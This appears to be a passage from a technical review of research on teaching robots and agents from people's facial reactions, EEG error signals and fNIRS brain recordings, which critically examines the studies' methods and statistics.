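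Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers tested live learning with ten friends in their homes. These observers had not contributed to the training data, were not paid, and did not drive the taxi first. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than a random policy would have. In seven, it ended up favouring one of the two rankings, out of six, that put passengers first and so led to the best behaviour. Guessing would do this about three times in ten.

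This is direct evidence that an agent can improve its behaviour using live facial reactions from new people. However, the sample was tiny, and there were only three sessions in which the taxi became confident that passengers were the most valuable. Cui and colleagues think payment and practice would have improved the results. Their friends may also have been more expressive than strangers.

A random policy is also easy to beat. The researchers did not compare facial reactions with button presses, and a person with buttons could probably have taught the taxi much faster, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of six rankings. The taxi was given the size of every reward and the events that mattered, so it had much less to learn than a household robot would. Its actions also had few long-term consequences, so the test provides little evidence about whether an agent can learn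 to plan ahead from facial reactions.

The researchers then used the network's estimates of whether a reaction was good or bad to judge the movements of the robot arm that sorted cans. Fourteen of the original observers each watched seven of eight prepared movements. The network's average scores across observers ranked the movements in roughly the same order as the money they earned (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The network had never seen reactions to the arm, so this suggests that facial reactions to one task can help interpret reactions to another.

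But the network had already been trained on these people's faces, and averaging across people reduced the noise. The eight movements' average scores were also close together, between 0.045 and 0.163, so small errors could easily change their order.

In all the paid sessions, observers sat in an isolated room and concentrated on the agent. At home, a person may be cooking or watching television while a robot works, and may frown at the news rather than at the robot. Cui and colleagues suggest that future systems should first infer whether a reaction is relevant to the agent.

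### Detecting robot failures

Software can also use facial reactions just to detect that a robot has made a mistake, without working out what the robot should have done. A series of contests called ERR@HRI has tested how well software can do this. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) introduced the first contest, in which software looked for failures using people's facial expressions, speech and body language. The data came from 23 people who talked with a robot that coached them on well-being.

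The second contest covered conversations with a social robot or a voice assistant. According to *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), nine teams registered, and the two that submitted models beat the organisers' baseline. In both contests, entrants worked with measurements the organisers had extracted from the recordings.

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) gave entrants the original webcam videos instead. One set of recordings, the Bystander Affect Detection dataset, shows 45 people watching 46 short videos. A robot or a person fails at something in 40 of those videos, and nothing goes wrong in the other six. Entrants had to tell from a viewer's face which kind of video was playing.

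The organisers' own network did little better than chance on nine people it had not seen. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to videos with and without failures, was 50.4%. Because 87% of the test recordings involved a failure, a program that always answered "failure" would have had an F1 score of 0.93 at detecting failures. The network scored 0.89, and only 0.11 at recognising videos without a failure.

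A second dataset tests whether software can infer people's expectations. Researchers showed 29 people the beginnings of 30 videos, stopped each one before the outcome and asked whether it would end well or badly. The organisers' network predicted each answer from about two seconds of the person's face. Given one recording of a viewer who expected a bad ending and one of a viewer who expected a good ending, it would correctly identify the more pessimistic viewer about 56% of the time. The accuracy is low, but the goal is useful because a robot that recognised a worried face could stop before anything broke. The labels also record what viewers expected, which is closer to a judgement than how the video actually ended.

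Three teams submitted models to the 2026 contest, and each beat the organisers' network on at least one task. Parreira and colleagues do not report the teams' scores. The organisers used fairly small networks trained on 36 people for one task and 23 for the other, so their results are a poor guide to what the best current AI could do.

The viewers' reactions may also have been hard to read because they had no stake in what they were watching. Cui and colleagues' paid observers stood to lose money when the taxi hit a car, and some museum visitors were competing with their families. People watching a stranger's robot drop something have less reason to react. These studies used different software and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether having a stake made the difference. Researchers could easily test this by showing everyone the same robot and paying only half of them according to how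 well it does.

Even a good failure detector would give an agent only part of the information it needs to learn. The videos in the first dataset last about 15 seconds on average, and each has a single label for whether it contains a failure. An agent would still have to work out which action caused the problem and what to do instead. For safety, though, the robot might only need to stop and ask when it detects a failure.

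### Deliberate and spontaneous expressions

The museum study found that instructed expressions are easier to read, but they take effort, so they should be compared with buttons. The study's network misread more than one key press in five even under the best conditions, whereas a button rarely sends the wrong signal. Deliberate expressions therefore make most sense for people who cannot easily use their hands or whose hands are busy. For many others, saying "no" would be about as easy as frowning and much clearer.

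Deliberate expressions can also follow a simple code. Broekens counted a smile as a reward, and the observer knew this and could smile accordingly. The same rule is risky with people who have not agreed to it, since smiles in the taxi experiment were uninformative. A decoder trained on exaggerated expressions may also miss the smaller ones of people who do not know they are teaching. Hoque and colleagues' software had similar trouble with expressions that were not acted.

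A smile is easier to interpret when making people smile is part of the agent's job. Laughter is a reasonable measure of success for a comedian, for example, but not for a taxi. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor that worked with 34 preschool children over two months. It used their facial expressions to estimate how pleasant and engaging they found its behaviour, and adapted how it motivated each child. Other researchers have used an audience's smiles and laughter to train a robot's sense of humour.

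Agents with other jobs could use a few deliberate judgements to help interpret spontaneous reactions. Veeriah and colleagues' face-reading agent used occasional button presses to learn what its user's expressions meant. A household robot could do the same with an owner who had not been told to make faces. Each time she pressed a button to correct it, the robot would learn how she looks when she disapproves. It could then look for the same expression when she didn't press anything.

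This would avoid a universal rule about smiles, and the labels would reflect her own opinion instead of a score. It might also suit people with unusual expressions, if those expressions are consistent. But she may look different when she has decided to intervene than when she is mildly annoyed and lets a mistake pass. To test the idea, researchers would need to ask people about some of the actions they let pass and compare the answers with the robot's guesses.

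## Agents trained on error signals in EEG

A person who sees a robot make a mistake may produce an error-related potential (ErrP) in their EEG even if they don't frown. Researchers have used ErrPs to train cursors, robot arms and game agents. In some experiments, people watched the agent while it learned. In others, the agent learned from recordings of people who had watched a different robot, or from correct answers used in place of a brain response. An agent's improvement is evidence that a brain can guide it only if the brain was responding to that agent's actions.

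### From an action to a probability of error

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people's EEG as they watched an agent play simple games on a grid. The researchers processed each move in five steps:

1. The agent moved once every 1.5 seconds, and the game sent a message to the recording software, which marked that moment in the EEG.
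2. A filter removed frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 40 Hz, which gets rid of slow drifts and some electrical noise.
3. The software cut out the 800 milliseconds after the move and measured the voltages relative to the 200 milliseconds before it.
4. A second filter combined the electrodes in the way that made the response to the move stand out most from background activity.
5. A classifier compared the result with average responses to correct and wrong moves. If the score passed a threshold, the move counted as an error.

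Some later systems use a small neural network called EEGNet as the classifier and base the reward on its estimated probability of an error, p, instead of a yes or no. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses a reward of 1 − p. A later study by Kim and colleagues, on the simulated arm whose success rate rose from 22% to 37%, uses 0.5 − p. If p is 0.8, the agent receives 0.2 under the earlier formula and −0.3 under the later one. This constant difference of 0.5 per step doesn't matter if every episode has the same length. But if an episode ends when the task is done, a reward of 1 − p can teach the agent to delay finishing, because the reward is never negative.

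The third step works only if a mistake becomes visible at a definite moment, as it does on a grid.

### Accuracy across people, tasks and days

Xu and colleagues used three games. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right towards a target. In Catch, a cart has to catch a falling egg. In Maze, the agent looks for a fixed target on a grid of 100 squares. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a decoder gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong move than to a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Decoders trained and tested on the same game had an average AUC of 0.89 for Maze, 0.83 for Catch and 0.77 for Wobble.

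Training a decoder on the agent's own task is rarely practical because someone has to label the wrong moves, and a person who could do that for every move would have little need for EEG. Xu and colleagues trained decoders on one game and used them on another without further training. A decoder trained on Catch, where the right move is obvious, scored 0.81 on Maze, while one trained on Wobble scored 0.69. The choice of training game can therefore matter more than the switch to a different game.

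Each decoder was used across games but only for one person, and accuracy varied considerably between people. The paper describes five participants, although its table of individual results for Maze lists twelve. In that table, the decoders recognised 60% to 80% of wrong moves (73% on average) and 56% to 85% of correct ones (70% on average).

The decoder also recognised 77% of wrong moves into a new square, compared with 72% of mistakes in which the agent stayed where it was. Nine of the ten most easily detected mistakes were moves into a new square. An agent trained on these labels would receive slightly too little punishment for getting stuck.

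Kim and colleagues trained a decoder on eleven people and used it on a twelfth, to avoid calibrating it for each new viewer. It was right between 70% and 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some. For those few, the robot was learning from nearly random feedback, which an average across viewers would not show.

*Error-related Potential Variability* (Poole and Lee, 2023) compares watching a mistake with experiencing one. Nine people each wore four electrodes while they watched a square move towards a goal and sometimes go the wrong way, then steered it themselves. They also watched and then played a game similar to Flappy Bird in which a ball has to avoid obstacles. Mistakes were easier to detect in the EEG when people were playing than when they were only watching. This is a drawback for training agents, because the person usually only watches. People always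 watched before they played, so practice may have contributed to the difference.

Using a decoder on a task it wasn't trained on generally lowered balanced accuracy by about five to eight percentage points. Even within the obstacle game, a decoder trained on people's own collisions did poorly on collisions they watched, while one trained on watched collisions did much better on their own. Someone who will supervise a robot should therefore probably calibrate the decoder by watching one.

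A decoder's output is also only loosely a probability. When training EEGNet, Poole and Lee repeated the error examples until they were as common as the others. A network trained this way will tend to overestimate p when real mistakes are rare.

Less is known about how well a decoder works on a later day. Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, warn that performance can decline as the person's mental state changes or the electrodes shift. Poole and Lee recorded each person in two sessions, but their training data always included other recordings from the session they tested, which could make a decoder look more durable than it is. If a household robot needed a fresh calibration every morning, implicit feedback would be much less convenient.

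### Robots that learned while people watched

The early live experiments used tasks with only a few choices. Poole and Lee's review describes one by Chavarriaga and Millán, in which an agent searched for a goal. When it moved away from the goal and the decoder detected an ErrP, the agent became less likely to make that move again.

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate and colleagues extended this approach to a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Twelve people watched the devices try to reach targets. Each device learned where to go from error signals decoded from the viewers' EEG, so the viewers didn't have to control its individual movements.

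Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) had people teach a robot arm the meaning of hand gestures. The arm started with no links between gestures and actions, and learned from the ErrPs that followed its responses. The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* puts the accuracy of error detection in this line of work at about 87%. It found 13 studies of ErrPs in human-robot collaboration, all in laboratories.

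These experiments are the most direct evidence that a person's brain can guide an agent, because people's responses to the agent's behaviour then changed that behaviour. But a robot with only a few actions can try each one repeatedly, so the decoder's random errors average out. The person also needs to recognise a mistake immediately, which is easy when a cursor moves away from its target and harder when a robot makes a poor plan.

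Vukelić and colleagues (2023) used a more realistic three-dimensional robot simulation. EEG feedback helped the robot learn faster, and it performed about as well as a robot trained on feedback that people gave deliberately. Few other studies of ErrPs include this comparison, which is a more demanding test than comparing the robot with one that receives no feedback.

### Labels collected before training

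Larger tasks require more judgements than anyone can comfortably give. In the simplest version of their method, Xu and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the decoder detected an ErrP. The agent needed about 2,070 judgements to master Maze. At 1.5 seconds per move, a person would have to watch for 52 minutes without a break to train the agent once.

Each person's session for a game lasted less than 15 minutes, enough for at most 600 moves, and the researchers averaged their results over ten runs, so they must have reused recorded responses. These responses were relevant because the people had seen moves in the same maze, but the people could not respond to the agent's progress.

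Xu and colleagues' main proposal was to collect all the labels before the agent's training begins. A search program generated 10 or 20 complete games, with moves that were reasonably good but varied. People watched these games, and the decoder labelled every move as right or wrong. The researchers then trained a model to predict which moves the person would consider right, and used its predictions to reward the agent, so nobody had to watch the agent learn.

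The model has to cope with labels that are wrong more than a quarter of the time. It assumes that the person prefers moves with higher Q-values, but not with complete certainty. Her probability of choosing action a in state s is:

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)/τ) / (sum of e^(Q(s, b)/τ) over all actions b)

The setting τ controls how consistently she picks the best move. The algorithm fits the Q-values by maximising a sum in which each "right" label adds π and each "wrong" label adds 1 − π. If the decoder labels a move right three times and wrong once, the sum is 3π + (1 − π) = 1 + 2π, which is highest when π = 1. The fit therefore follows the majority of labels, and the one contrary label has no lasting effect. This protects against occasional random mistakes, but if the decoder usually misreads a certain kind of move, the fit will follow the wrong labels.

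The model's Q-values then have to become a reward. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

extra reward = [Q(s, a) + t(s)] − γ × [highest Q(s′, b) + t(s′)]

The function t adds the same amount to every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action the model ranks highest there. The researchers used both the labelled games and unlabelled random moves to choose t so that the extra rewards would be small and smooth. Without t, the agent learned more slowly.

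As in DQN-TAMER, the weight on human feedback shrinks over time. The weight is 3e^(−k/80), where k is the number of games played, so it starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and is below 0.2 after 240.

With this method, the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as an agent without human feedback. It used an average of about 506 judgements, 75.56% fewer than the 2,070 used by the version in which a person judged every move. At 1.5 seconds each, 506 judgements take less than 13 minutes, which is feasible even for an expert with little spare time. *Evaluating robotic actions* proposes EEG feedback for surgical robots because labelling their actions by hand would add to doctors' workload.

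The saving is less impressive given the maze's size. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves in each has at most 400 combinations of square and move. People therefore provided more labels than there were different moves to judge, although some moves came up repeatedly and others not at all. A robot arm has far too many possible positions for people to judge every move. The model would have to generalise from the few situations people had seen, and the maze is too small to show how well it can do that.

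Xu and colleagues also did not train an agent on the same games with scrambled labels, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the brain responses rather than the rest of the method. Still, the labels were real responses to moves in the maze that the agent had to learn. The experiment is a fair test of whether people's brain responses can be used to teach an agent in advance, but not of whether they can be used to correct it as it learns.

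### ErrPs against key presses

Xu and colleagues argue that ErrPs are better than deliberate labels. To test this, they asked anonymous online workers to watch an agent in a maze and press one key for correct moves and another for wrong ones. The agent moved correctly 80% of the time. The researchers excluded 94 of the 281 participants for responding to fewer than half of the moves.

| Time between moves | Correct moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly | Comfort (1 to 7) |
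|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 74% | 53% | 5.4 |
| 1.0 s | 70% | 53% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 s | 56% | 22% | 3.9 |

At 1.5 seconds per move, the EEG decoder averaged 73% for wrong moves, much better than the workers' 53%. For correct moves, the workers did slightly better, with 74% to the decoder's 70%. Xu and colleagues call the workers' 53% "only marginally better than random labeling", but this seems unfair, because a missed key press apparently counted as a wrong answer. Someone who guessed randomly and sometimes failed to respond would score below 50%.

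The comparison also involved different people under different conditions. Laboratory participants sat in front of a researcher's screen wearing electrodes, while the online workers could have been doing something else as they watched. The workers also had to press a key for every move, although pressing one only for mistakes would have been enough and much less tiring. A fair test would have the same people watch the same moves twice, once with a single error button and once with only the EEG. The experiment shows that manual labels become unreliable when an agent moves twice a second, but the researchers did not record EEG at that speed, where responses to successive moves would start to overlap.

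### Stand-ins for a live viewer

Some studies described as learning from ErrPs do not train the agent on ErrPs. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues trained an agent to tell from EEG whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand. They planned for ErrPs to correct the agent when it guessed wrong, but in the experiment they assumed perfect error detection and based the reward on the true answers, with 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

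This is a reasonable first check on the learning algorithm, and the researchers are open about it. It also showed that the agent stayed close to chance for two of the nine people in a public dataset, despite perfect feedback, because their EEG signals for imagined left and right movements were too similar. The researchers separately recorded people playing a game of Snake in which the snake turned the wrong way 5% of the time. They found a clear average ErrP in 21 players, but the agent never used this signal.

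The two simulated-arm studies by Kim and colleagues are harder to classify. Both used the same stored EEG from twelve people who had watched another robot, and the decoder processed these recordings while the simulated arm trained. In the earlier study, the arm had to pick up a red can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. It trained for 150,000 steps, which would have required 83 hours of EEG if each step had needed a new two-second recording.

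Neither paper explains how the researchers chose a stored recording for each action of the arm, and the meaning of the results depends on how they did it. A program may have judged whether each action was good, then picked a matching recording of a person seeing a correct or incorrect action. The arm would then have learned from the program's judgments, though the decoder's mistakes would have reversed some of them. Alternatively, the recordings may have played in a fixed order, whatever the arm did. The signal would then have contained no information about the arm, and any improvement would have come from chance or from the effect of random rewards on how the arm explored.

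Playing the recordings in scrambled order would help to settle this, but neither study reports such a control. The earlier study's results fit the first explanation better. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with EEG feedback, compared with none when it was rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions. A detailed reward based on an ideal path raised success to 54%. A noisy copy of a program's judgement could plausibly produce a success rate between those two.

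Kim and colleagues are generous in calling a performance of 39% with EEG feedback "comparable" to 54% with the detailed reward. They also suggest that the arm learned people's preference for keeping a safe distance from objects, but they compared its path with one defined in advance, not with anyone's stated preference. The arm's paths were no more efficient with EEG feedback (0.59) than without it (0.60), on a scale where 1 is ideal.

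### What the spreads allow one to conclude

The later study varied the weight α on the EEG reward. The figures after the ± signs appear to be standard deviations.

| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
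| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

These spreads are close to the largest possible. If success rates average m, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), which happens when every result is either 0 or 1. For an average of 0.37, the limit is 0.48, and the reported value is 0.45. The arm therefore probably succeeded nearly every time in some tests and failed nearly every time in the rest, rather than succeeding about a third of the time in each test.

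Whether a weight of 0.3 really helped depends on how many independent training runs, n, are behind each average. The standard error of the difference is:

√((0.38² + 0.45²) / n)

With five runs per condition, the standard error is 0.26, which is larger than the improvement of 0.15. With 60 runs per condition, or five for each of the twelve people, it falls to about 0.08. The improvement is then about twice the standard error, which is borderline evidence. Kim and colleagues also chose the weight of 0.3 because it did best out of five, and the best of several noisy results tends to be partly lucky.

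The drop to 0.14 at a weight of 0.5 is even less certain, since it is only 0.08 below the result without EEG. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. The two studies together give little guidance on how strongly to weight the signal, even for similar arms and the same EEG data.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight makes the arm more cautious, because collisions were lowest at a weight of 0.5. But the difference is tiny compared with the spread of about 15. An arm that rarely gets as far as moving the object may also have fewer chances to hit something.

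### A live comparison with ratings

*Neuroadaptive haptics* (Gehrke et al., 2025) compared live EEG with deliberate ratings in the same system. People wearing a virtual-reality headset and a haptic glove picked up an object and put it down. The object changed colour when they grasped it, sometimes with a sound, a vibration or both. The agent had to find out which of these four options best matched the person's expectations.

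Each person first rated 140 grasps on a slider for how consistent the experience was with the real world. The researchers split the ratings at the median and trained a decoder to tell high-rated grasps from low-rated ones, using the EEG from the first 600 milliseconds after each grasp. The agent then chose the options itself. In one block of trials it learned from new slider ratings, and in another only from the decoder's output. It stopped after choosing the same option five times in a row.

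The decoder was right about 70% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.8. That F1 score is less impressive than it sounds, because labelling every grasp a good match would score 0.67 if half of the grasps were good matches. The decoder may also have partly learned to recognise the vibration itself, because people rated vibration highest on average and the brain responds to a buzzing glove whether or not the person likes it. The researchers subtracted the first 50 milliseconds to remove physical interference from the glove, but this would not remove the brain's later response to the touch.

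Eight people completed both blocks. For three of them, the agent settled on the option they had originally rated highest when it used ratings, and for two when it used EEG. Choosing at random among the four options would be right for two of the eight on average, so neither result is evidence that the agent learned what people wanted.

The ratings are a valuable control because, without them, we might blame the EEG for the agent's failure. In many runs, the agent made only about 25 to 30 choices, or roughly seven per option. Suppose the decoder labels the best option a good match 70% of the time and another option 50% of the time. After seven tries of each, the best option will have more good-match labels in only about 70% of runs, and the agent has to compare it with three others.

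People's preferences also shifted. Ratings of vibration and of the colour change alone rose during the first block, and the only clear preference was for vibration over sound. The option with the highest average rating may have been only slightly better than the next, or no longer the favourite by the time the agent was choosing.

The preprint of *Neuroadaptive Haptics* described the agent's performance as comparable with the two kinds of feedback, but the published version is more cautious. The agent took the same number of steps on average with each, but the difference varied between people, with a standard deviation of 11.6 steps. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to five steps as equivalent, and eight people were too few to establish equivalence. Equivalence also wouldn't show that either kind of feedback is useful, because two methods that both perform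 at about chance can be equivalent.

Gehrke and colleagues suggest collecting feedback more often within each interaction, which would give the agent more evidence before people get tired. Another option is to use a model of the viewer's responses instead of a live viewer. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) does this for driving by predicting the EEG response from images of the scene, so nobody has to wear electrodes while the agent trains.

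## Agents trained on blood-flow signals from the brain

An ErrP depends on a mistake becoming visible at a particular moment, and many mistakes don't. For example, a robot arm can glide smoothly towards the wrong shelf for several seconds without making any single movement that would startle a viewer. A blood-flow signal may suit such mistakes better, because the blood response to each moment of brain activity lasts for several seconds. Responses to successive moments add up, so the recording behaves like a running average. A viewer's slowly growing doubts could shift that average without producing a clear ErrP.

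The drawback of blood-flow signals is their lag of five to seven seconds. The signal arrives too late to stop a robot arm from dropping something, and an algorithm can easily credit it to the wrong action. Such mistakes are less common when the agent behaves consistently well or badly for long stretches, because an error in the assumed lag then matters only around each switch between good and bad behaviour.

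### Watching and steering three agents

Santaniello and colleagues at Tufts University built a dataset to test whether fNIRS recordings contain usable information about an agent's performance. They recorded 25 people aged 19 to 27 using three simulations: a robot arm that moves a cube to a marked spot, Lunar Lander, and Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Each simulation had a passive task, in which people watched the agent, and an active task, in which they steered it with a keyboard or game controller. Each person did three or four of the six tasks, for two to five minutes each.

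The researchers asked the watchers to observe the agent and reflect on its performance. The watchers didn't have to report anything, but they were judging the agent on purpose, unlike someone cooking dinner near a household robot.

In the passive tasks, the agent started each attempt well and sometimes switched to worse behaviour for the rest of the attempt. The researchers labelled behaviour as optimal, suboptimal or worst-case. Behaviour was suboptimal if the arm moved smoothly to the wrong place or the lunar craft landed outside the flags. It was worst-case if the arm jerked about and dropped or threw the cube, or if the craft crashed. Binary labels put suboptimal and worst-case behaviour in one class.

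Each action also received an error score based on ten near-optimal policies. For the two games, the score is the average of −ln(p) across the ten policies, where p is the probability a policy assigns to the chosen action. If every policy assigns it 50%, the score is 0.69, and if every policy assigns it 1%, the score is 4.6. None of the labels were based on participants' opinions.

The decoders received windows of five to seven seconds, with a new window starting every one or two seconds. Each window took its label from its last moment, even though the blood-flow response lags behind what the viewer sees. A window from 14 to 20 seconds mostly contains responses to what the viewer saw between 7 and 15 seconds. If the agent started to fail at 17 seconds, the window is labelled as a response to failure, although that response has barely begun. This should matter little when a failure is long,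 but if the bird hits a pipe soon after going wrong, hardly any windows from that failure may be labelled correctly.

### Scores for known and new people

The researchers trained a small neural network on one group of people. They tested it on the same group, on new people, and on those new people again after calibrating it with about 20% of their data. The table gives F1 scores for the binary labels. Random guessing would score 0.50.

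| Task | Known group | New people | New people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robot, steering | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Lunar Lander, steering | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, steering | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

For new people, the decoder was no better than guessing on average. Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration raised the binary scores by 17%, relative to a starting score of about 0.49. The averages in the table rise by 13%, to 0.55, which is only about a tenth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. With three levels, where guessing would score 0.33, calibration raised the average by more than 40%, from 0.29 to 0.41, but the decoder still gets the level wrong most of the time.

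An agent would learn slowly from such a weak signal. By Griffith and colleagues' formula, it needs about 130 labels that are right 55% of the time before it can be fairly sure about one action. If a viewer's headband gives one independent reading every six seconds, collecting those labels takes 13 minutes per action.

More data would probably help. In *The Tufts fNIRS Mental Workload Dataset & Benchmark*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a similar headband to tell whether people were doing an easy or a hard memory task. Their best accuracy on new people rose from 66.9% with recordings from 16 other people to 72.2% with recordings from 64. Accuracy for individuals still ranged from about 30% to 100%, so a few users would get feedback that was wrong more often than right.

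Memory load is also an easier target than approval. *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) tested ten kinds of decoder on 23 tasks from public datasets. On new people, most decoders distinguished mental arithmetic from rest with 60% to 87% accuracy. In two other tasks, the decoders had to sort emotional experiences into four classes, by whether they were pleasant or unpleasant and high or low in arousal. Accuracy was 24% to 27%, where guessing would give 25%. Both tasks used the same 31 people, and a decoder that only had to separate pleasant from unpleasant might do somewhat better. But these results give little reason to think that a headband can currently tell whether a stranger's experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

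### Whether the test windows were new

The scores for known groups are much better than those for new people. Some gap is expected because brains, skulls and headband positions differ between people. Another possible cause is that the decoder was trained on most of the data used to test it.

Six-second windows that start one second apart share five-sixths of their data. Santaniello and colleagues put 60% of the data in the training set and do not say whether they kept overlapping windows in the same set. If they assigned windows at random, about 84% of test windows would have had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, usually with the same label. Huang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had avoided this by putting each 80-second block of the memory task entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Santaniello and colleagues based their training methods on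 that study, so they may have done the same.

A decoder can score well without learning anything about the brain when neighbouring windows are split between the training and test data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, attached EEG electrodes to ten watermelons. They cut the recordings into pieces and labelled them as if the melons had been looking at pictures, feeling emotions or listening to speech. When pieces of the same continuous stretch were in both the training and the test data, a simple network recovered 83% to 89% of the labels by recognising slow electrical drift. Accuracy fell to chance when each stretch was used only for training or only for testing.

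The same thing seems to happen with fNIRS. In *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026) estimated the mental load of 38 people in a driving simulator. When they split overlapping windows at random, accuracy was close to 100%, which they attributed to leakage. Accuracy was at best 56% on people the network had not seen. It still reached up to 97% when they removed the overlap but kept the random split, so leakage can occur even when windows share no data.

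How much this matters depends on what the training and test data share. *CoupleFlow* (2026), which uses EEG to decode whom a listener is attending to, found that testing on windows from trials used in training inflated accuracy by 17 to 32 points. When whole trials were held out but used the same stories as the training trials, the inflation was at most 2 points. A random split of the Tufts recordings would risk the larger error because many consecutive windows had the same label. Once an agent started to fail, it kept failing until the end of the attempt.

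The classification scores are some evidence against severe leakage, since a decoder that could recognise neighbouring windows should have scored well above 0.72. The error scores look more suspicious. Santaniello and colleagues' models accounted for about 80% of the variation in error within known groups and almost none of it in new people. It is odd that the same recordings would predict the exact size of an error so well but separate good behaviour from bad so poorly. An earlier report on the project, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), found that nearest neighbours was one of the best methods for predicting error. This method copies the answer from the most similar windows in the training data, and with a random split those would often be windows that overlap the one being tested.

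Leakage could also explain part of the benefit of calibration, if some of a new person's calibration windows overlapped with their test windows. When Huang and colleagues kept the blocks apart, calibrating a model trained on 64 other people did not improve its average accuracy. Their model was already trained on much more data, though, so calibration had less room to improve it.

Overlap also affects error bars. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that cutting a recording into four times as many windows doesn't produce four times as many independent tests, even if the people in the test are new. The reported spread of the robot-watching score for new people is only 0.01, which is probably far too small to indicate how the decoder would do on the next person.

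### Workload and boredom

After the tasks, participants filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire, rating how mentally and physically demanding the tasks were, how rushed and frustrated they felt, how much effort they made and how well they did. They gave steering higher workload ratings than watching on nearly every scale, and found the lunar craft especially demanding to steer. Watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird was the least work, and participants called it "boring".

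With three levels of performance, the known-group score was 0.36 for people watching Flappy Bird, hardly better than guessing, and 0.51 for people playing it. One possible reason is boredom. Low effort is supposed to be an advantage of implicit feedback, but a bored viewer may stop evaluating the agent, leaving nothing to decode. Players also had to work harder when the bird was in trouble, so the decoder may have detected their effort instead of their opinion. Everyone did the passive tasks first, so players had more experience by the time they took over.

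The ratings also don't show whether using a headband takes less effort than giving ordinary explicit feedback, which is the comparison that matters most to someone choosing a feedback method. Nobody in the experiment watched an agent and rated it, and steering a spacecraft is much harder than pressing a button when the spacecraft does something wrong.

### Guiding a robot with stored recordings

In July 2026, Santaniello and colleagues trained a simulated arm on the cube task using brain recordings from 21 people. These people had watched or steered a similar arm in the earlier experiment, but nobody watched this one learn. The arm practised by itself and also learned from the stored experiences, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the brain recording made at the time. A decoder used the recording to estimate how good the action had been.

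The researchers used this estimate to change the reward, the target for the Q-value, or the priority for replaying the experience. For a decoder that sorts actions into classes, the formula is:

new value = (old value + c × μ) × β

Here c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical value for the class it chose, and β is a weight. Suppose an action's Q-value target is 2, β is 1, and the typical values are 3 for good actions and 1 for bad ones. If the decoder classified the action as good with 70% confidence, the target would rise to 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1. If it classified the action as bad with the same confidence, the target would rise only to 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.7. The arm would then favour actions classified as good.

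Changing the Q-value targets helped most, whether alone or combined with the other two changes. Changing the priorities gave a small but fairly consistent improvement, and changing the reward made little or no difference. The baseline learned from the same stored experiences without the decoder, so the extra demonstrations can't account for the gains. However, the main comparison shows each method at its best value of β, and the baseline had no equivalent setting to tune. Each learning curve is an average of five runs.

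Adding bonuses to the reward made no difference, although adding an amount to the reward is mathematically equivalent to adding the same amount to a Q-value target. The amounts were different here because the formula scales each bonus to typical values of what it changes, either rewards or Q-values. If good and bad actions usually earn about the same immediate reward, because the payoff comes only when the cube arrives, their bonuses will be nearly the same too. Q-values include future rewards, so they distinguish good actions from bad ones better. Santaniello and colleagues give a different explanation, that Q-values influence the policy more directly.

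The recordings helped the arm early in training, but not if it received them after its success rate had passed 20%. The arm learned faster from recordings of people watching than from recordings of novices steering, probably because the watchers' recordings came with better demonstrations. About half of the actions the watchers saw were near-optimal, while many of the novices' attempts at steering were poor.

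### What the noise test can show

To check that the brain signal was responsible for the improvement, the researchers flipped a share of the decoder's answers. The arm's advantage over the baseline from changed Q-values shrank as they flipped more answers. They concluded that the improvement came directly from the brain signal.

The test shows that correct answers help, but it doesn't show that the decoder got them from brain signals. Santaniello and colleagues trained the decoder on "all available participant data" and then applied it to recordings from the same dataset. They do not say that they kept those recordings out of the training data. Every recording came with a known performance label, so the decoder, a neural network, could have memorised the labels.

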